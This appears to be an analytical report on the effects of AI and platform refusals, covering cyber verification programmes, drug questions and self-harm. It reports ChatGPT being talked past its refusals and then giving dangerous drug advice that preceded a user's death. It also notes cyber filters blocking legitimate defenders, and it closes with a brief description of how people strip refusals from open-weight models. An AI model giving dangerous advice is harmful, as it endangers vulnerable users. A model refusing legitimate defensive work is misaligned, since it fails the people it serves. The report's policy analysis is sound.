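OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that relax their safeguards for security professionals who verify their identity, and both programmes predate the attack. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added further tiers, including a more permissive model for the most thoroughly vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic already invited people to apply through its *Cyber Use Case* form if its filters blocked legitimate work.

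Hugging Face didn't mention either programme in its disclosure. Anthropic's approval might have helped only partly, because around the time of the incident its programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access after the attack, when Hugging Face already had a working alternative.

Anthropic has since expanded its programme. Under the terms of 6 October 2026, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants choose among three tiers:

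| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

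Hugging Face's log analysis would fall under Defense Access. An individual needs a paid plan and government photo ID. An organisation must supply its registration details and confirm that it follows security practices such as replacing its access keys at least every seven days.

OpenAI's June 2026 terms are also open to both individuals and organisations, and put malware analysis in the middle of three access levels. OpenAI reviews each request and doesn't say how long a decision will take. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI has also reserved its newer GPT-6 Cyber model for approved security customers.

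Even a two-day wait for verification is slow in an emergency. GLM-5.2 finished the analysis in hours, and Hugging Face published its first disclosure three days after the attack ended. Verification therefore mainly helps teams that obtain it beforehand, and a team that plans that far ahead could also set up a local model.

Many small companies would call in an outside firm after a break-in, and Anthropic requires that firm to get separate approval for client work, which takes about another week. OpenAI lets approved staff analyse systems they have permission to test, but those staff can't extend their access to customers.

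Verification should keep some defenders from switching models by removing many of the refusals that would prompt them to, but it is unclear how many defenders would stay. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of how to apply don't include figures for how often verified users still meet refusals or turn to other models. Both companies warn that some refusals will remain. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. This restores the oversight that a local model lacks, but it puts off anyone who wants to keep an attacker's data in-house.

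Developers could also change how they judge requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex the task is, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it, rather than deciding by stated intent. A request to decode commands that an attacker has already run would probably do well on such a test, because the answer helps the victim far more than it helps a new attacker. The victim would then get help without having to apply for anything.

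## Where do people take drug questions, and how good are the answers?

Unlike Hugging Face's staff, who could check GLM-5.2's work against their own systems, someone who asks about a pill usually can't check the answer, so they depend more on the quality of the source. Critics of refusals assume that a refused user will often end up on a forum, and that the forum will be a worse source than the assistant.

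### The usual sources

People who use drugs have long taken their questions to friends, dealers and harm reduction workers, or to online forums and reference sites such as Erowid, one of the largest websites about psychoactive drugs. For *That would be such a game changer*, Frank, Jawa and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 clients of a harm reduction service in New London, a small city in Connecticut. Some said that people who use drugs there know one another and pass on information by word of mouth. The service also has a whiteboard where clients can warn each other about bad batches. One woman who had recently moved to the area knew nobody, so she couldn't rely on word of mouth.

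Others mentioned Reddit and Bluelight, a forum where people with experience of drugs share what they know. One man had read on Reddit about a new form of fentanyl in New York and Canada months before it reached his area, but he found the site too broad, with posts about different drugs from all over the world. The woman who had moved said that moderators on sites like Bluelight discourage detailed posts about particular bags of drugs, and that the sites don't tell people which local services are good.

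Chatbots are the newest source, and people ask them about many health topics besides the drug questions that the Rutgers survey covered. A 2026 poll by the Kaiser Family Foundation found that roughly a third of US adults had asked chatbots about physical health in the past year. OpenAI reported in January that 40 million users a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

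These findings don't show that chatbots have replaced friends or forums. The Rutgers researchers surveyed young adults in general, while Frank's team interviewed people with a median age of 45 who already used a harm reduction service. To predict where users would go after a chatbot refuses to answer, researchers would need to ask the same group about all of these sources and the order in which they try them.

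### What a well-run forum does

Daath, a Hungarian website about psychedelic drugs, is an example of a forum with strict rules. *Online drug user-led harm reduction in Hungary* (Móró and Rácz, 2013) reviews the site's first ten years, based on a decade of participant observation. By then the site had about 1,200 visitors a day and more than 8,000 registered members.

Anyone could read the forum, but people had to pass a test to comment. Applicants had to correctly answer all 12 multiple-choice questions, which the software drew from a pool of 64 about psychedelics, harm reduction and the forum's rules. Those who failed could try again immediately with new questions. The site aimed for a pass rate of about half, to keep out people with little interest in the subject.

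Members could post only 8 to 12 comments a day, at least three to five minutes apart. The limit encouraged them to think before writing, and Móró and Rácz say it also carried the message that drugs shouldn't be central to anyone's life. Four administrators enforced rules against discussing where to get drugs, and the site turned down advertising from shops that sold drug-related products. It let under-18s take part because many Hungarian teenagers had already tried drugs. Members took more care with younger users and often advised them against taking a drug.

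Daath's members were also quick to notice new dangers. They described bad reactions to batches of Ecstasy that later turned out to contain another drug, and lung problems from cannabis mixed with fine quartz sand, before the media reported either. They noticed the cannabis-like effects of smoking mixtures sold as "Spice" long before laboratories found synthetic cannabinoids in them. An assistant can repeat such a warning if it finds one online, but only after someone has taken the drug, felt ill and written about it.

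With these practices, Daath was more than a place where strangers guess. It is less certain that they made its answers accurate, because Móró and Rácz didn't check a sample of posts for errors or follow what readers did. The administrators' rules mainly covered drug sales, crime, abuse and advertising, so it would have been largely up to other members to correct a wrong dose. The entry test ensured that those members knew the basics. Some users reported that the site had helped them avoid fake pills, but Móró and Rácz acknowledge that many harm reduction practices of this kind remain unproven.

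Daath isn't representative of every forum either. The review is 13 years old, and many forums have no entry test. Daath also generally excluded opioids, stimulants and prescription drugs, so someone worried about a sedative would have found little help there.

### How a forum can mislead

According to Móró and Rácz, Daath's most important safety service was a database of Ecstasy pills. It held 2,708 short reports, about three for each of 889 pills. Users identified each pill by its colour, logo and shape and described how it made them feel. The database classed 66% of the pills as having effects like those of MDMA, the drug that Ecstasy is supposed to contain. Yet only 1.4% of the Ecstasy pills that Hungarian authorities seized in 2009 contained MDMA and nothing else.

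The two figures cover different pills and periods, and a pill that contains MDMA plus something else could still feel like MDMA. But the gap shows that users can tell little about a pill's contents from how it feels. Dealers can also sell a new batch that looks the same but contains something different, so an accurate report about last month's pill could mislead someone who buys this month's.

Personal accounts of drug experiences have a similar weakness. Daath published them unedited, and Móró and Rácz note that people may be less likely to write about bad experiences because they are ashamed or have lost interest in drugs. People who died from taking a drug could not write about it at all. A reader could therefore read dozens of honest accounts and conclude that a drug is safer than it is.

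Forums also mix advice on avoiding harm with advice on getting a better effect. Móró and Rácz describe members as seeking both "smaller minuses and bigger pluses". Even a warning can attract people. One of the men in Connecticut said that when some users hear about a dangerous batch of heroin, "they run to it", presumably because they assume it's strong.

### Comparing forums with assistants

Forums may give wrong answers, but that doesn't mean an assistant would do better. A fair comparison would put the same questions, worded as people really ask them, to both, and have experts rate the replies without knowing their source. The experts should weigh errors by severity, since a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong date for a drug's discovery. They should also count the questions that the assistant refuses and those that nobody on the forum answers.

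The result would depend on when the person reads the thread. Suppose that a share *d* of forum questions get a dangerous first reply, and that other members have corrected a share *c*(*t*) of those replies by time *t*. Someone who reads a thread at time *t* then finds an uncorrected dangerous reply with probability

$$d\,(1 - c(t))$$

If the assistant gives a dangerous answer with probability *a*, the forum is safer when

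$$d\,(1 - c(t)) < a$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12% of first replies on a forum are dangerous, that members correct three quarters of those within an hour, and that the assistant gives a dangerous answer 6% of the time. Someone who acts on the first reply is twice as likely to get a dangerous answer from the forum as from the assistant. After an hour, only 3% of the forum's first replies are dangerous and still uncorrected. That is half the assistant's rate, which stays at 6% because a private chat has no other members to correct the answers.

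Most people on a forum read without posting. At Daath, 59% of registered members had never commented, and only 564 people had commented in the latest year. A user whose question an assistant refused would probably find an old thread, where any corrections have already been posted. But the thread was written for someone else, and the reader may be smaller, have less tolerance or take other medicines. An assistant can ask about these things, although it often doesn't.

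A comparison would also need to follow each conversation past the first answer. An assistant may start with a sound warning and abandon it later, and on a forum, other people may join the discussion and disagree with one another.

The studies of drug questions covered so far don't make this comparison. Choo's team and Wang's team scored assistants against material from harm reduction sources, but neither scored forum replies in the same way. The 2024 study that Filter describes came closer, because its questions were real posts from Reddit recovery forums, but its clinicians didn't rate the Reddit users' replies alongside the AI answers. Rating both would have been a start towards a fair test, though the results would still apply mainly to people trying to stop taking drugs, who ask different questions from someone about to take one.

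### Sam Nelson's 18 months with ChatGPT

People often cite the case of Sam Nelson in arguments about drug refusals because ChatGPT first refused him and later advised him. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) draws on chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the news site. The logs show that Nelson, a psychology student at the University of California, Merced, had anxiety and depression and was using drugs heavily to treat himself.

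When ChatGPT refused a user's question about kratom in November 2023, he replied 11 seconds later, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab. If he had found little about the drug online, as he told ChatGPT, he had tried other sources first and turned to ChatGPT because they didn't help. Critics of refusals describe the opposite order, in which people turn to other sources after an assistant refuses.

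Nelson went back to ChatGPT after it refused his requests. His parents' lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 12 May 2026, dates his questions about mixing drugs from January 2024 and reproduces a refusal from that April, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT stopped refusing after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It claims that OpenAI had cut months of planned safety testing to about a week, and that its rules required the new model to inform users about subjects such as drugs without trying to change their minds. It also alleges that ChatGPT stored a note that Nelson had a severe substance use disorder and used such details to personalise its advice.

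The change is less clear-cut in the logs that SFGATE describes. In February 2025, ChatGPT still warned Nelson that he could not safely take a "high dose" of a sedative with another drug. After a short exchange in which he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific advice. At other times he presented his questions as theoretical or ordered ChatGPT not to dodge them. The new model may have made it easier to get advice, as his parents allege, but Nelson had also had more than a year to learn how to get it. OpenAI has acknowledged that a model's safety training can weaken during long conversations.

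ChatGPT often encouraged Nelson as well as informing him. During one session with cough syrup, he said he had got stuck in a loop of asking it things, and it answered, "I'm here for it, so keep texting away." Hours later he suggested taking more next time, and it praised the plan as "rational and focused". According to the complaint, he was sending about 1,400 messages a month, on all subjects, shortly before his death. That is roughly 47 a day, several times what Daath would have let him post.

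On 17 May 2025 a friend used Nelson's account to report that Nelson had taken a huge overdose of a sedative. ChatGPT called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours it kept answering questions from the account, and its advice became less cautious. When Nelson described a worrying symptom and asked not to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT mentioned a possible cause but told him that what he felt was normal. Nelson survived that night. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have told Nelson he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers.

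He told his mother about his drug and alcohol use that month, and on 30 May they went to a clinic, which gave him a number to call for a psychiatrist. Shortly after midnight he asked ChatGPT whether a second drug would ease the nausea from one he had already taken. It warned him that the combination was dangerous and said to take the second drug only if he hadn't had other depressants, substances that slow the nervous system. But it said the second drug could help, suggested an amount and offered more help if the nausea continued. His mother found him dead that afternoon. He was 19. Tests showed he had died from a mixture of depressants, including one ChatGPT had told him to avoid in that situation.

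Accounts of the last conversation differ. In Tech Justice Law's press release *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers says ChatGPT recommended the combination "without offering even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". Turner-Scott has since told the US Congress that ChatGPT assured her son the combination was safe, according to a September 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi.

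Neither statement fits the logs or the family's own complaint well. PPC Land reports that the complaint quotes ChatGPT, earlier in the same conversation, describing a similar kind of mixing as "how people stop breathing". The stronger criticism is that ChatGPT gave a warning and then a recommendation that undercut it. Gizmodo's *Family sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT's advice led to son's overdose death* reports that the complaint also alleges ChatGPT never told Nelson to seek urgent medical attention.

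In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking and said he had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available (*Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*). The company said ChatGPT isn't a substitute for medical care and that its current safeguards guide people to real-world help. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

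### What each side takes from the case

Nelson's parents believe the refusals should have continued. They want the court to make OpenAI build in fixed refusals for questions about illicit drugs, end conversations automatically during medical crises and pause ChatGPT Health, its health service, until independent experts certify it as safe. Turner-Scott told CBS News that OpenAI "took away the programming" that would have stopped the conversations. The order of events supports them, because ChatGPT refused at first and the fatal conversation took place after it had started answering.

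However, their remedy might not have covered the last conversation. Nelson was asking about products that shops sell openly or doctors prescribe, so a rule about illicit drugs might not have applied. Ending chats during a crisis would require ChatGPT to recognise the crisis, which it did on 17 May but failed to do two weeks later. Ending the chat after the first emergency reply would have spared Nelson the worse advice that followed, but it would also have cut off his friend, who might have needed guidance until an ambulance arrived.

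Many harm reduction workers see the first refusal as part of the problem. Virdi's *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice* quotes Rhana Hashemi, a Stanford researcher who founded the drug education organisation Know Drugs. Hashemi calls the case a reminder that young people want information to stay safe, and says that when institutions don't provide it, young people "still go looking" without adult guidance. Nelson said in his first message that he wanted to avoid an overdose, but ChatGPT told him nothing about how to avoid one.

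But the workers Virdi interviewed don't argue that ChatGPT should simply have answered. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who founded Rebel Harm Reduction, says it's a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give people doses, and thinks 18 months of contact with a real person could have saved Nelson's life. Joshua White of the Fireside Project, which runs a psychedelic support line, worries that chatbots keep validating people when validation is dangerous. The law review essay, discussing the final reply, argues that a warning followed by a recommended dose may be worse than silence because it suggests that someone has already taken account of the danger.

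Each side has to guess what Nelson would have done if ChatGPT had responded differently. If it had kept refusing, he might have talked to his mother sooner, asked a forum, or taken the drugs without asking anyone. If it had given careful advice from the start, he might have followed it, but he didn't follow the one condition it set on the last night. The logs record only what he asked ChatGPT, so they can't show whether he also read forums.

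The case is therefore weak evidence about displacement, but it shows that an assistant's answers can be very dangerous, which matters when comparing them with the sources people turn to after a refusal. SFGATE compares the reliability of the advice Nelson received to that of a Reddit comment and points to signs that OpenAI trained its models on years of Reddit threads. ChatGPT also used a term for levels of intoxication that is common on Reddit. If the advice did come from forums, Nelson got it without replies from other members, who might have told him to stop.

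### Tools built for drug questions

Some harm reduction organisations are trying to offer a safer alternative to both forums and general chatbots. Cranstoun, a British charity, and Substancy, a digital health company, developed Drugbot, a chatbot for people who use drugs. They worked on it with harm reduction professionals in the summer of 2023 and at first gave only professionals access. That December, they released an early public version that let users give anonymous feedback.

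Drugbot also refuses some questions. According to Filter, it avoids questions about buying or making drugs, and it doesn't give its own guidance on medical detox or recommend medication. If a user's messages suggest an overdose risk, a wound or a first injection, it encourages them to contact a person. Users asked for help finding local services, so the developers added a tool that searches by location. Paige Hoe, who leads Cranstoun's innovation programme, describes the bot as a starting point.

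A moderator of the Reddit forum r/Drugs pinned a post about Drugbot, so the forum was directing members to an AI tool designed to refer them to human services. When a general assistant refuses a question, it could similarly refer the user to Drugbot or a local service. ChatGPT suggested only "a health care professional" to Nelson.

Filter's information about Drugbot comes mainly from the bot's developers and concerns its design. The article doesn't say how many people use the bot, how often it makes mistakes or how many users contact the services it suggests. Drugbot's narrow scope should prevent some of what happened to Nelson, but his case also shows why developers need to test how their bots handle long conversations with users who are intoxicated and keep pushing for a different answer. Brenda Curtis, who co-wrote the 2024 study of AI answers, wants such tools to be clinically validated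 before anyone uses them in high-stakes situations, then continuously checked for errors.

Frank and colleagues asked their 37 interviewees about an app that would match people with local services and let them share warnings about drugs. Twenty-six were enthusiastic, and the other 11 said no or maybe. The feature interviewees mentioned most was information from other users about the local drug supply. They also wanted practical details they found hard to get by phone, such as how long a detox programme lasts, what medication it provides and what time a shelter makes people leave.

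A general assistant would have difficulty providing much of this. It can explain what a sedative does, but it can't report what is in this week's drug supply in New London unless somebody there has published it. Some of the models that Choo's team tested had difficulty even naming local services. If refused users mostly want local information, they might look elsewhere even if the assistant answered.

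Privacy was the most common worry among the doubters. They feared the police would use the app to watch people who take drugs, or that relatives would see it on their phones. One man thought posts about where to buy drugs could lead to violence. Most participants were willing to accept the usual privacy standards for apps, but everyone in the study already used a harm reduction service and had agreed to an interview about their drug use. People who avoid such services might trust an app less, and Cranstoun says it built Drugbot to reach them.

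## What happens when self-harm information is refused or removed?

*Anyone who is struggling can call Samaritans free at any hour on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or 988 in the United States.*

The main argument against refusing drug questions is that some people will take the drug anyway and need to know how to survive it. Questions about suicide methods are different, because an accurate answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one. Corrections from experienced members, which make drug forums safer, would therefore make a forum about suicide methods more deadly.

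Time also matters more because a suicidal crisis can pass, so a delay can save a life if the danger is over before the person finds what they were looking for. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) cites systematic reviews which found that restricting access to the means of suicide, both physically and cognitively, is crucial to prevention. A refusal might restrict access slightly. But it doesn't help someone who already knows a method and has what they need, and it causes little delay if the person can find the same information with one search.

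Whether refusing saves lives on balance depends on how many people go somewhere worse. Suppose someone's chance of dying is *n* if they find no information about methods, *a* if the assistant supplies it, and *f* if they find it on a forum whose members also encourage them to go ahead. If a share *d* of refused people end up on such a forum and the rest find nothing, refusing leads to fewer deaths when

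$$d f + (1-d)\,n < a$$

As long as the forum is more dangerous than finding nothing, this is the same as

$$d < \frac{a-n}{f-n}$$

In an invented example, the risk of death is 20 in 10,000 for people who get no information (*n*), 30 for people the assistant answers (*a*) and 60 for people who reach the forum (*f*). Refusing then helps if fewer than a quarter of refused people reach the forum. If the assistant's answer added only one death in 10,000 instead of ten, that limit would fall to one person in 40. The limit would rise if some refused people called a crisis line or a friend, since their risk is probably below *n*. For questions about a dangerous drug combination, a good answer makes *a* smaller than *n*, so refusing helps only if it sends people to a better source.

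### Does access to methods lead to more deaths?

The gap between *a* and *n* is hard to measure because nobody can ethically give suicide instructions to one group and withhold them from another. The closest thing to a test was in 1991, when a manual on how to end one's life became a bestseller in the United States. Peter Marzuk and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City in the year before and the year after its publication. Deaths by the method it recommended rose from 8 to 33, and investigators found a copy at the scene of 9 of the 33. The city's total number of suicides didn't rise.

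This suggests that the manual mostly changed how people died, not how many died. If the same holds for assistants, *a* is close to *n*, and refusing to describe methods prevents few deaths.

But the city's total is a weak test of that idea. Suppose, as a round number, that a city has 600 suicides a year and that each year's count varies only by chance. The difference between two years then has a standard deviation of about

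$$\sqrt{600 + 600} \approx 35$$

The 25 additional deaths by the recommended means would be fewer than that, so the total could easily stay flat even if every one of those people would otherwise have lived. The study shows that readers followed the instructions, but it can't establish how many would have died anyway.

*Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect online, with far more data. It compared the monthly rate of US Google searches for the names of pro-suicide websites from 2010 to 2021 with suicides in the same month and the following three. It excluded four peaks in searches that coincided with events such as a news article, since such events would have prompted searches by curious readers as well as people at risk.

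Among people aged 10 to 24, deaths by one method were up to 79% higher when searches were most frequent than when there were none, and deaths by another were up to 55% higher. Deaths by a third method were up to 33% lower three months after searches rose. Total deaths in this age group were not significantly linked to searches. This resembles the pattern in New York, where the methods changed but the total did not.

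By contrast, total deaths among adults aged 25 to 64 were up to 10% higher in the month after searches rose. However, a second statistical model reversed both results. It showed no link for adults, but showed total youth deaths rising in the same month as searches. The findings are fragile because they depend so much on the choice of model. National search rates also can't show whether the people who searched were the people who died, and something else, such as a bad economic month, could raise both searches and deaths. Kelsall and colleagues describe their results as suggestive and call for more research.

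Both studies suggest that information influences which methods people use, but neither establishes how often it causes a death that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Refusing to describe methods therefore addresses a plausible risk of unknown size. This seems reasonable because the harm is irreversible and most people who ask in a crisis have little legitimate use for an answer, provided the refusal doesn't send many of them to much less safe sources.

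### Do people use the help they see?

Like assistants, search engines point people to crisis lines. Since 2010, they have gradually added notices that show a helpline's details when someone searches for suicide-related terms. They still show the ordinary results, so they offer help without refusing the search.

Cheng and Yom-Tov examined anonymous logs of suicide-related searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan over ten months in 2016 and 2017. Of the people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click. Chance could easily explain the difference. Most people who clicked on the notice also opened other links on the page.

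People who click on a helpline notice may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also compared search engines. At the time, Google showed notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom. That makes Hong Kong and Taiwan the useful cases:

| Place | Later searched for methods: Bing, no notice | Later searched for methods: Google, notice |
|---|---|---|
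| Hong Kong | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| Taiwan | 63.5% | 61.2% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The published percentages for Hong Kong match groups of only 23 and 28 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of a notice there, good or bad. People who choose Bing may also differ from people who choose Google.

The notices are meant to get people to call a helpline, but the logs don't record calls, and someone who calls may not click on anything or search again. Cheng and Yom-Tov acknowledge this, and conclude that the notices do no harm and that any benefit to people's searching is small. They found that the number of ordinary results about prevention did predict searches for prevention information over the following week. This was a correlation too, but it suggests that a phone number alone may do less than a page full of useful material.

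### What chatbots do when the user says no

Unlike a search notice, a chatbot can respond when someone turns down a crisis line. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested this in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 for each of 17 chatbots. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements, written by clinicians, that expressed a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined it, for up to ten rounds, then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

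Every chatbot recommended outside help and almost always named a specific service. In 99.7% of conversations, the recommendation came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 of the ten rounds of declining, so it nearly always stopped after the first "no". Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 rounds. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations.

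A chatbot that stops recommending a crisis line may still ask about the user's safety. The four Claude models did so in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash brought up outside help again in 99.3% of conversations but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of replies. The user had already turned down this recommendation up to ten times.

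Repeatedly urging a person to seek outside help seems unlikely to work if it's unclear why they are declining. They may have had a bad experience with a hotline, fear that somebody will call the police, or have no private place to talk. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173, or 2.0%, included a question about such barriers. Programmes that train members of the public to help someone in a suicidal crisis treat such questions as central to persuading the person to accept help.

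The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This may keep a user talking to the chatbot instead of going to a pro-suicide forum, but it may also keep them from turning to a friend or a doctor. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner, though they couldn't say why.

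The study had no human participants, so it shows what chatbots do but not where people go. The script also used the same words each time it declined, whereas a real person might explain, soften or change their mind. None of the opening statements asked for a method, so the chatbots had no such request to refuse. The study covers what an assistant offers alongside a refusal when used through a developer's interface, without the extra instructions a consumer app may add.

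Nepal and colleagues give reasons to expect many real people to decline when offered a crisis line. Most people who see crisis-line information while searching about suicide don't call, and people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If so, the people who most need a crisis line will often decline an assistant's first offer of one.

### When Instagram restricted eating-disorder tags

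Social media companies began removing self-harm material before AI assistants began refusing to write it, and their users' public posts leave a better record of what people did next. In 2012, Instagram began blocking searches for some tags used to promote eating disorders and putting warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined about 2.5 million posts to see how the people who used these tags responded.

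Members altered the spelling of the tags to evade the filter, and the spellings became more elaborate over time. Participation in the groups that used altered tags was 15% to 30% higher, and their posts contained more toxic and self-harm content. The restriction seems to have left the most committed members on the same site but made them harder to find.

These members persisted, but people who gave up when their usual tag stopped working don't appear under the altered spellings, so a study of those posts can't count them. If the restriction drove away casual visitors, the remaining posts would look more extreme on average even if nobody had become more extreme. A teenager who might have come across the original tag by accident would also be less likely to find the new one.

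Misspelling would probably work less well on an assistant than other kinds of rewording do, because a language model usually recognises a misspelled word.

### The forum that followed a Reddit ban

In March 2018, Reddit banned a suicide community for breaking its policies on content that promotes self-harm and specific methods. This case is more serious because the community moved to a forum with fewer rules. An observational study of posts on that forum describes it as the banned community's successor, set up so that people could discuss suicide and methods without the screening of larger platforms. The forum launched the month of the ban and attracted tens of thousands of members, according to BTPM (2022).

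The New York Times published an investigation of the forum in December 2021. In Nawaz and Mufson's *Why a website with explicit directions for suicide remains active*, a PBS interview, the reporters Megan Twohey and Gabriel Dance say they analysed more than 1.2 million messages and reviewed police and coroners' records. They identified 45 members who had died, most of them under 30. They also found about 500 members, roughly two a week, who had narrated a suicide attempt on the forum and never posted again. Twohey and Dance infer from this that the true toll is probably hundreds higher. Some of those 500 may have survived and stayed away, so the figure isn't a count of deaths.

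The other members make such a forum more dangerous than a page of instructions. They discussed their plans, encouraged one another, and replied with good wishes when someone described an attempt in progress. Dance told PBS about a 16-year-old in Utah who joined while worried about a painful stomach illness. Within days another member had encouraged him to use a particular method, and within three months he was dead. Dance believes the boy did not know how to end his life before he joined. If so, access made a difference in his case, whatever its effect on national totals.

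LBC's *Bereaved families urge Burnham to order inquiry into ‘suicide grooming’ forum* reports that the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, links at least 164 UK deaths over five years to the forum. It also reports campaigners' claim that coroners had raised concerns about the forum with public bodies about 65 times. These records establish that people used the forum before they died, but not how many would have lived if it hadn't existed, because an inquest examines one death and has no comparison group.

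### Did the ban create the demand or move it?

People wanted to talk about suicide online before Reddit's 2018 ban. Motherboard's *People are dying after joining a pro choice suicide forum* describes similar communities that have existed in many forms over several decades. In one thread about how members had found the forum, several mentioned an article from 2015.

The ban seems to have moved some users to a worse place. Reddit could remove posts and suspend accounts, whereas the new forum's operators pinned instructions to the top of the page. The new forum also had its own name, which people could search for and pass on. But if the old community had stayed open, anyone using Reddit, one of the world's most popular websites, could have reached it in one click. The ban may have increased the danger for users who moved to the new forum while protecting others who would have come across the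 old community by chance.

Weighing these effects requires knowing how many members didn't move to the new forum, which the published figures don't show. The forum's total membership, in the tens of thousands, can't be used to estimate this, because people joined over several years and many may never have used the Reddit community. A researcher would need a list of the accounts active in the Reddit community in early 2018 and a way to match them to accounts on the new forum. People often change their usernames when they move, so even careful matching would count some who moved as having stayed away.

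April Foreman, a psychologist on the board of the American Association of Suicidology, told Motherboard that removing the forum wouldn't appreciably change the number of suicide deaths. She pointed out that suicide was a leading cause of death among young people before the internet existed. Two bereaved mothers in the same article are certain that their children would be alive if they had never found the forum. Both views could be right, because the forum could cause enough deaths to matter a great deal but too few to noticeably change the US total of more than 47,000 suicides a year.

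### Blocking the forum in the UK

The UK has since tried to cut off access to the forum nationwide. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a case in April 2025, and on 1 July the forum blocked visitors with UK internet addresses. At first the page those visitors saw promoted ways around the block, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025). The forum removed that advice after Ofcom intervened, but in November the charity Samaritans found a copy of the site at another address, which UK users could still open.

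Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 in May 2026. LBC reported at the time that the community had also spread to a server for Minecraft, a video game popular with children. Registered UK members could still log in to the forum until the provider closed that route as well.

On 20 July, Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) announced that the forum's own block now covered the vast majority of UK users and that Ofcom had no legal routes left. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site only while the site is breaking the law, and the forum's block had ended the breach. The forum's provider hadn't paid the fine. Major search engines had removed their links to the forum, which may matter more than the fine for people who don't yet know its name.

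Ofcom wants stronger powers. In *Online Safety Act*, a 6 October letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggests letting the regulator seek a court order against a site that has blocked UK users but could easily return. Griffiths also suggests making clear that one order can extend to copies of the same site.

People can still get past the block with a VPN, which disguises their location. Ofcom acknowledges this but doesn't report how many UK visitors used one, moved to a different forum or stopped looking. Setting up a VPN takes some effort and a little time, which might be enough to deter someone in a short crisis but probably not an established member who has friends on the forum.

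An assistant's refusal is a much weaker barrier than a national block. It stops one product from answering but doesn't affect access to search engines or the forum. The UK measures could make refusals more effective, because someone who is refused and then searches for a method would be less likely to reach the forum by accident.

### What people were looking for

Motherboard's reporter read hundreds of posts on the forum and found that people had come to it because they felt too censored elsewhere. One member said the main reason for joining was open discussion of methods, but also praised the absence of platitudes and guilt-tripping. Another said they had found more sincere support there than from any doctor or therapist.

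An assistant can talk frankly about suicidal thoughts and still withhold methods. Someone who says they sometimes wish they were dead isn't asking for instructions, and may never act on the thought. The journalist Anna Borges, whom Motherboard quotes, wrote that being unable to talk about her suicidal thoughts made them harder to live with. If an assistant ends the conversation as soon as someone mentions such thoughts, that person has a reason to look for somewhere else to talk about them.

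Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested didn't do this. All but the three that recommended outside help most persistently offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after the user declined help. If a chatbot continues the conversation but answers everything with a hotline number, its replies may sound like the platitudes that the forum's members complained about, but if it never mentions other people again, the user could come to depend on it alone. Nepal and colleagues say that researchers have yet to test which kind of continued conversation best helps people seek help.

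## Do uncensored models and jailbreak communities absorb refused users?

Members of the suicide forum said they came because they felt censored elsewhere. Some AI companies advertise uncensored models to people who have the same complaint about assistants. Thousands of these models are free to download, so refused users have alternatives. But researchers have mostly counted models, downloads and applications, so it is hard to establish how many refused users switch to them.

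### How people reach an uncensored model

Companies that release open-weight models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads such a model can change it, and some people remove the refusals. They may retrain the model on conversations without refusals, suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal, or merge the model with one that already answers everything. The GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face's staff used was open-weight but not uncensored.

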